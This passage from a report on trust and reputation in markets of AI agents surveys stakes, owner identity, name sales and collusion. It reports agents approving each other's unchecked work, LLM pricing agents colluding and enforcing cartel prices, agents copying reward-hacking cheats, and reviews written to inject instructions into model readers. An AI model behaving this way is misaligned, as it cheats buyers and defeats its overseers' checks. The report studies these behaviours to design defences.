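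Gatta and colleagues find a similar effect. If the cost of capital per period exceeds 1 − γ, a larger stake can bring agents with a lot of business closer to cheating. In the slow-changing case, the larger stake doesn't push any of them into cheating as long as honest work remains profitable. They leave open what happens when stakes are so large that honest work is no longer profitable. Paying interest on stakes would reduce the problem.

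Stakes can also lower the quality of honest work. In a version of the model where agents never cheat, a larger stake reduces their effort, because extra business earns them less, which makes a good reputation less valuable. A designer should set the stake just high enough to deter cheating.

A stake has to grow with the number of jobs in progress. If ten copies of A work under one name and each can steal 30, they can take 300 at once. If each copy earns 2 per period, the shared name is worth 130 to keep, so the stake has to cover the remaining 170, and a fixed deposit of 17 would barely reduce the incentive to steal.

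An agent without capital can't post a stake, however honest it is. In the example, the stake of 17 is more than eight periods' earnings, and A would need it before its first job. Requiring a stake therefore brings back the problem that mutual credit was meant to solve. An owner or sponsor can provide the stake, but somebody then has to decide which newcomers deserve it.

### Who decides that an agent loses its stake

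Friedman and Resnick prefer entry fees to deposits because a deposit needs an authority to decide when a participant has forfeited it. A smart contract can make that decision only if a program can detect the offence, so it can't penalise bad translations.

*AgentCity* (2026), a proposed system for governing groups of agents, sets stakes so that an agent loses more by cheating than it gains. Software monitors agents for unusual behaviour, which isn't always misconduct, and its warnings can lead to a loss of both stake and reputation. If false warnings cost A its stake of 17 in 1% of periods, its expected loss is 0.17 per period, or 8.5% of its earnings. This loss grows with the stake, so agents with larger stakes have a greater need for a way to appeal.

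*Can We Govern the Agent-to-Agent Economy?* (Chaffer, 2025) proposes tokens that agents can't transfer and that serve as both identity and stake. Groups of people and well-rated agents would judge disputes, and a panel of people could review contested penalties. The proposal is purely theoretical and does not estimate what a review would cost.

### What stays the same behind a name

An owner can also keep a name but switch the model behind it.

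Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, tested whether an agent behaves the same way after such a switch. They gave three models the same description of a rule-abiding assistant and the same memories of resisting pressure to cut corners. Each agent first explained how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure, then chose what to do in a workplace scenario and faced a challenge to its choice. The experiment had 5,760 runs, with scenarios from 12 regulated fields.

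Switching models sometimes changed how often the agent followed the rules and sometimes made no measurable difference. The shared description and memories helped one model a lot and the other two hardly at all. All three models consistently promised to comply, so buyers could not have detected the change by asking the agent. The study measured obedience to workplace rules, not honesty in trade, but it shows that an agent's record with one model can be a poor guide to its behavior with the next.

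An agent can also change without its owner intending it to. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) describes agents that resumed a conversation and seemed to work normally but had reverted to the model's default identity. The software had stopped supplying the instructions that defined their role, and 15 earlier turns of conversation were not enough to preserve that role.

*Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) defines a lasting agent by its identity, memory and code, so an agent that changes models is still the same agent. This suits an owner who wants an assistant to remember unfinished work, but a buyer of translations may care much more about which model does the translating. A registry could serve both by recording the date of each model change and a digital fingerprint of the agent's instructions. Buyers would then know that the model or instructions had changed,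 but would still have to test whether the work was as good as before.

### Buying and selling names

An owner can also sell a name, including one registered under ERC-8004. Gatta and colleagues point out that an ERC-8004 token identifies an agent on the blockchain but not anyone economically responsible for it.

Trade in names is not always harmful. Friedman and Resnick summarise two models by the economist Steven Tadelis. In the 1999 model, names can pass from more skilled sellers to less skilled ones, which makes reputations less informative but not worthless. In the 2000 model, owners who can sell their names privately when they leave have a reason to behave well until then. The same incentive could discourage cheating on an agent's last job before its owner shuts it down, because cheating would lower the price of the name.

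However, a thief may pay more for a name than an honest buyer would. In the earlier example, an honest newcomer would pay up to 13 for A's name, because having it avoids ten periods without work. Someone planning to steal 30 would pay up to 30. If the new owner had to post a stake of 17, the thief would lose it by stealing and so would also pay at most 13. The stake that deters A from cheating therefore also removes the thief's advantage in bidding for A's name.

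Readers could instead ignore all ratings from before a sale. That would make names hard to sell to thieves, but also remove the owner's reason to behave well before leaving. Some sales would remain hidden anyway, because an owner can hand over the password or key that controls an agent without transferring its token. Chaffer's non-transferable tokens have the same weakness.

### How many owners are behind the names

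The count of 1.5 million agents and about 17,000 owners on the social network Moltbook comes from *Hacking Moltbook*, a report by the security company Wiz on a database that Moltbook had left open to the public. Wiz reported the flaw on 31 January 2026. Anyone could register millions more agents with a simple program, and Moltbook did not check whether an "agent" was software. Fortune (2026) and the Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* repeat Wiz's count, so they don't independently confirm it.

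Most of these agents may have done very little. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) found about 185,000 active agents in more than 4 million posts, although its data may cover different dates. The number of owners is also uncertain, because Wiz counted owners' accounts and one person could have several.

The open database also exposed the agents' authentication tokens, which would have let anyone act as any agent on the site. A registered owner who says somebody else used their agent to cheat may therefore be telling the truth.

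### Binding agents to accountable owners

One response is to require an agent ID that links each agent to a verified owner, through what Gong calls "Know Your Agent" checks. Reid and colleagues list agent identity standards among the gaps that researchers and standards bodies still need to fill.

Verifying an agent's owner reduces the stake it needs. If A's owner can never return after a theft, abandoning the name costs 20 instead of 13, and the necessary stake falls from 17 to 10. If the client also has a one in three chance of recovering the 30 in court, A needs no stake at all. A market could therefore require large stakes from unidentified agents and small stakes or none from identified ones, letting owners choose whether to put up more money or give up privacy.

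That choice would be hardest for owners with neither capital nor acceptable documents. Verification also gives the verifier the power to refuse people. It may not stop an owner who can set up a new company for each agent, unless the checks identify the people behind the companies.

Proof of personhood requires less information: it shows that an account belongs to a real person with no other account in that market, without revealing who the person is. In one proposal, people attend local gatherings held on the same day each year, and each receives one token, since nobody can be in two places at once. The once-only names described earlier work similarly but rely on an issuer that checks legal identities.

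For AI agents, the person who passes the test would be the owner. One person could still run fifty agents, but the market could apply a single credit limit to all of them and exclude them all if one cheated. The test fits companies less well, because a company is not a person and may need thousands of agents. A thief could also pay other people to pass the test, and could offer them more if the theft was worth more.

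Anonymous tokens also prevent a victim from suing the owner, because nobody knows the owner's name, though the market can still exclude the owner. A system that lets a court uncover the name makes lawsuits possible, but somebody has to keep a list of names that others could steal or misuse.

Friedman and Resnick note that using one identity across more markets makes people more accountable, because a bad record follows them further, but it also connects activities they may want to keep separate. If B's owner uses one identity to buy legal research, medical data and translations, anyone who links that identity to the owner learns about all three.

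### Who pays when an agent causes harm

Identifying the owner doesn't settle who is liable. The fault might lie with the owner's instructions, the model, a tool the agent used or the company that runs its wallet. Gong treats dividing liability among them as part of the infrastructure that agents need. Tomašev and colleagues warn that responsibility becomes hard to trace when many agents contribute to one result. Legal action also costs far too much to pursue over a bad one-cent translation, so liability mainly protects clients with large losses.

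A liable owner may still be unable to pay. Insurance can cover the loss, and a premium ties up less money than a stake. But Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, report that most insurance for harm by AI agents currently comes from older policies that don't mention such harm or charge for it, and that insurers have begun to exclude it. They think explicit cover could reach billions of dollars by 2030 if insurers share incident data and agree on standards.

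Insurers would also need to know which model each agent uses. Three providers supply the models for over 80% of deployments, so a single flaw could cause thousands of agents with different owners to fail on the same day.

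## Collusion and false reports among real participants

Agents with different owners can praise one another's bad work or agree to overcharge, even if each agent has a verified owner, a stake and an insurer. The ledger may still be accurate, because members of a price-fixing cartel can make real payments for work that was done well.

### Praise, accusations, threats and silence

Suppose A and C trade often and approve each other's work without looking at it. Each saves the effort of checking and gets a better record, so neither has a reason to stop.

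Cahyono (*Sticky Collusion*, 2026) studied a similar habit in pairs of agents that checked each other's coding work. The rules let an agent accept a result only after seeing its partner's complete log. But messages could hold only 200 characters and the logs ran to at least 2,000, so an agent that followed the rules had to reject everything. Accepting usually earned a reward, and pairs from three models learned to accept anyway. After Cahyono told them that the rewards had stopped, both agents still accepted in 56% of later rounds with GPT-6-Luna, 97% with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 100% with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

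Separating the pairs did not fully stop them from accepting unverified work. With rewards off, the experienced agent still did so in 56% to 99% of its verdicts, depending on the model, while a fresh partner never did. This is laxer than honest reviewing, but not the same as praising work they knew to be bad.

Participants can also use false complaints to damage a rival's reputation. A rival translator, E, can buy a one-cent translation from A and complain about it. In the earlier example of permanent exclusion, a clean record was worth about ten times the cost of a job, and one false complaint would destroy all of that value. Harsher penalties for bad conduct therefore also make false complaints more damaging. The ordinary agents in the ALIGN experiments coped with two colluding liars by comparing accusations with their own experience, but a buyer that has never dealt with A or E can't do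 this.

A buyer can also profit by threatening to file a false complaint. Suppose a bad review would cost seller A 50 cents in lost trade, and buyer B threatens to post one unless A refunds 5 cents for a good translation. A does best to pay, unless paying encourages other buyers to make the same demand. A public ledger makes further demands more likely because buyers can see which sellers give refunds.

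Sellers can make threats too, if they can rate their customers. A cheated buyer gains nothing from complaining and may get a bad rating in return, so it may say nothing. Suppose 90 of seller A's 100 jobs go well, 60% of the satisfied buyers leave praise, and 10% of the dissatisfied ones complain. The record then shows 54 good reviews and one bad one, which is about 98% positive, although only 90% of the jobs went well.

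### Retaliation on eBay

In eBay's early years, buyers and sellers rated each other, and either could see the other's rating before responding. *Trust Among Strangers in Internet Transactions* (Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2002) examined eBay sales from 1999. Buyers left feedback on about half of their purchases, and fewer than 1% of their ratings were negative. Buyers' and sellers' ratings tended to match, which suggests that people returned both praise and complaints. The ratings can't show how many unhappy buyers left no feedback.

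In 2008 eBay stopped sellers from giving buyers negative ratings. Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016) found in *Market Transparency, Adverse Selection, and Moral Hazard* that buyers' satisfaction then rose, although poorly rated sellers did not leave the market any faster. They conclude that existing sellers had started to behave better.

In *Engineering Trust*, Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2013) tested two other remedies in laboratory markets. One hid ratings until neither side could react to them, and the other added a rating that only buyers could give. Both made feedback more informative and increased trust and trade.

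Each remedy has a drawback. If only buyers can give bad ratings, sellers can't use ratings to warn one another about a buyer that demands undeserved refunds. Hiding ratings delays warnings, so a fast agent can cheat many buyers before the first complaint appears. It also removes one reason to leave ratings, the hope of getting praise in return.

On a public blockchain, agents can hide their ratings by first publishing a cryptographic hash of each one and revealing the ratings later. They need to combine each rating with a secret random number before hashing it, because otherwise anyone could identify a score from 0 to 100 by computing all 101 hashes. The registry also needs a rule for agents that see the other side's rating and then refuse to reveal their own.

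### Making mutual praise less useful

A registry can limit how much any one partner affects a score. Suppose C has given A 60 ratings, all of 100, and 40 other customers have given A one rating each, averaging 70. A's simple average is 88, but it drops to 71 if each partner is counted once.

But C may be a loyal customer whose 60 purchases are good evidence that A does good work. Counting each partner only once discards that evidence and penalises a specialist with one large client. It also gives A more reason to create Sybil reviewers, and does little against twenty real participants who agree to praise one another.

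Audits target false approvals directly, but they work better on some models than others. Cahyono penalized agents for each unverified acceptance and sent an audit message naming the violation. The share of rounds in which both agents accepted fell from 83% to 19% with GPT-6-Luna, but only from 100% to 82% with DeepSeek and from 100% to 86% with Gemini.

Removing the limit on message length worked much better. Agents could then read the complete logs, and they accepted only 2 of 135 pieces of deliberately faulty work. This suggests that penalties for not checking work do little good unless agents have a practical way to check it, which they may not have for a one-cent translation.

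### How a record can hold a cartel together

A cartel is a group of sellers that keep prices high instead of competing. Any member can gain by secretly undercutting the others, so a cartel needs to detect and punish members that do.

Suppose A and E are the only translators. Each day a buyer asks both for a private quote on 100 short translations and takes the lower one, choosing at random if they match. Each translation costs 2 cents to produce, and the translators can charge 4 or 5 cents for it. The table shows their average daily profits in cents.

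| Quotes | A's profit | E's profit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both quote 5 | 150 | 150 |
| A quotes 4, E quotes 5 | 200 | 0 |
| Both quote 4 | 100 | 100 |

Both sellers quote 5, and each plans to quote 4 forever if it discovers that the other has undercut it. A gains 50 on the day it undercuts E. If E finds out, A loses 50 on every later day.

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, derive the condition for such an arrangement to last. Let G be the one-day gain from undercutting, L the daily loss once high prices collapse, and q the chance that the rival detects the undercutting. Sellers keep prices high if

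γ ≥ G / (G + qL).

Here G = L = 50, so the condition becomes γ ≥ 1/(1 + q).

| Chance of detection | Patience needed |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.91 |
| 25% | 0.80 |
| 50% | 0.67 |
| 100% | 0.50 |

If quotes and payments are private, E can infer very little from one lost order, because it loses half of all orders anyway. If the buyer pays on a public blockchain, E can see that A received 400 cents instead of 500. Sellers with γ = 0.8 can keep prices high when detection is certain, but not when the chance of detection is 10%. The buyer then pays 25% more, even though the record contains no false entries.

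A record can also help A and E shut out a cheaper rival, F. They mark F as bad, then do the same to anyone that trades with F. This follows the stern judging rule, which treats help for a bad recipient as misconduct. C may then refuse to sell searches to F to keep its own trade with A and E. A and E need only a public list of who traded with whom to enforce the boycott.

### High prices among language-model sellers

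In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. The agents could not communicate, but they saw each other's past prices. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion.

The researchers ran the market 21 times with each of two prompts. Both prompts led to prices above the competitive level, the level at which neither firm could gain by changing its price alone. Total profits were close to those of a monopoly when the prompt stressed profitability, and lower when it mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. A later version of the paper reports that the findings also hold for GPT-5.2.

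Other models don't always collude to the same extent. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1. Prices ended above the competitive level in 76% of runs with the profit-focused prompt and 29% with the other prompt.

In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), five buyers and five sellers traded for 30 rounds, and sellers colluded significantly more when they could message one another. A registry that publishes free-text reviews and replies could give competing sellers a similar way to communicate.

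Competition from more sellers usually helps limit collusion. Keppo and colleagues ran ten markets of each kind with agents based on a version of DeepSeek-R1, all instructed to value future profits.

| Number of sellers | Price above the competitive level for two sellers |
| --- | --- |
| 2 | 22% |
| 3 | 36% |
| 4 | 11% |
| 5 | 3% |

High prices don't prove that sellers are punishing one another. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested for punishment by copying a market partway through and forcing one seller in the copy to cut its price for one round. They compared its rival's response with what happened in the original market. A rival that cared only about its current profit would cut its own price by 29% to 44% as much, so only a larger cut would count as punishment.

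Of nine models that the researchers prompted but did not train, only GPT-5.2 punished price cuts, on average by matching them in full. Even so, prices reached cartel-like levels in only two of its eight sessions. Other models often charged high prices because they used poor rules, such as staying near a familiar number whatever the currency, and hiding prices from rivals wouldn't fix that.

Agents can learn to enforce high prices through training. Tran and Yu trained a small model against a rival that kept undercutting it, and the model learned to match the cuts. In four of nine training runs, copies of the trained model then kept prices near the monopoly level and made large price cuts unprofitable for one another. No model learned to start a costly price war on its own.

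### Do public price histories raise prices?

Keppo and colleagues also hid one seller's past prices from the other. Prices were then 7% above the competitive level, compared with 22% when both sellers could see each other's past prices. They did not test what happens when neither seller can see the other's past prices.

*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing a public record. The agents first set prices after seeing a detailed history that included their rival's prices, and they charged about as much as a monopoly would. The researchers then changed what the agents could see and ran each version five times. Hiding the rival's prices roughly halved the gap between the agents' prices and the competitive level, as did replacing the detailed history with a summary. Doing both lowered prices further. Shortening the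 detailed history made no such difference, so deleting old prices may not help if recent ones stay public.

Results varied widely between runs, and hiding prices doesn't always restore competition. In one market with two different kinds of agent, the lower of the two prices averaged 0.36 when each agent could see the other's prices. When the researchers hid the first agent's prices from the second, the average fell to 0.26, still more than twice the competitive level of about 0.11. The second agent could tell from its own sales that high prices were still profitable.

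### Reviews that influence the model reading them

A language model receives both reviews and instructions as text. A reviewer can exploit this by writing a sentence meant for the model rather than a person, such as a false statement that the registry has already verified the seller or an instruction to ignore older complaints.

An ordinary sentence can change an agent's commercial decisions. Fish and colleagues returned their markets to an earlier point and replaced an agent's notes with a single sentence about avoiding a price war, and the agent then charged more. A stranger's review could have less effect, because an agent may trust its own notes more.

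One defence is to have a separate program turn each review into a few fixed fields, such as a score and a type of fault, so that the agent holding the money never reads the reviewer's words. A reviewer may still fool that program, but at worst this produces a wrong entry rather than a direct instruction to spend. The fixed fields leave out detail, and some weaker models in the ALIGN experiments cooperated less when they had only scores.

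### Copying misconduct from the record

Records can also spread misconduct by showing agents how others got away with it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with six models and about 20,000 agents, fixing the designs and predictions in advance. Agents wrote programs for problems with one faulty test. They could pass that test only by using a trick that their instructions forbade, but they could instead report the fault or submit correct code that failed the test.

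Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read their teammates' code and see whether the system had accepted it. Of those that saw an accepted cheat, 94% then cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 trials and reported the faulty test every time.

Rejecting cheats did not reliably stop other agents from copying them. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that saw them cheated too. In another, adding a line that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat reduced copying only from 96% to 68%. Warning agents before the system accepted a cheat mattered more. After a teammate's warning in the team chat, 20% of agents copied a cheat that had no label, but 82% copied one that the system had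 already accepted.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* (Constantin, 2026) describes how a way to fool an automatic grader spread in 27 minutes among 100 agents working on mathematics, although about a quarter of the agents reported the cheating.

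These results come from teammates working on code and mathematics rather than strangers trading services, but they suggest a risk for registries that publish finished work. If A skips half of a document and an evaluator approves the translation, other translators can see from the entry what A did and that it worked. A registry could reduce the risk by publishing the result without the method, and by waiting for further checks before marking a job as approved. But buyers would then find it harder to check the work themselves.

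### What to publish, and to whom

Making records public can deter cheating and help cartels at the same time, but different details matter for each.

| Published detail | How it deters cheating | How it can help a cartel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Broken agreements | Buyers can avoid the seller | Little, unless the agreement was itself to fix prices |
| Price of each sale | Buyers can spot overcharging | Sellers can spot secret discounts |
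| Names of trading partners | Readers can discount praise from close partners | Sellers can punish anyone that trades with a rival |

A registry could therefore publish complaints at once and prices later. In the example with A and E, suppose γ = 0.9 and E learns that A has undercut it only after T days. High prices last only if

γᵀ ≥ 0.5.

This holds for a delay of six days but not seven. E might still guess the truth, since it would lose seven orders in a row by chance less than 1% of the time. Delaying complaints by a week would be a mistake, because it would give sellers that do bad work the same advantage as sellers that undercut a cartel. Hiding prices and partners also has a drawback, because methods such as Anduin need both to rate sellers.

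Garra compared three other remedies. Adding a warning to the agents' prompts lowered prices, but they stayed above the competitive level. Charging sellers expected damages, which rose with the harm from high prices, brought prices close to that level. Adding a third seller that set its prices at random worked best. These are preliminary results from one model, but they suggest that new competitors help keep prices down. Rules that make newcomers pay dues or post large stakes can therefore protect cartels as well as honest buyers.

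Competition law targets agreements between people, as Tran and Yu point out, so it may not reach sellers that keep prices high without communicating. Authorities can still act against arrangements that help sellers coordinate. Keppo and colleagues cite the US Justice Department's case against RealPage, which targeted information-sharing. Owners can't count on blaming their software, since a department official warned in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance" (quoted by Fish and colleagues).

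An authority needs detailed evidence to act. Bichler and colleagues explain that the same average price can come from steady high prices or from one seller repeatedly undercutting another, so regulators need the price of each transaction. Rivals could use these prices to enforce a cartel. A registry could encrypt the prices and give only an auditor the key, but buyers and sellers would then have to trust the auditor.
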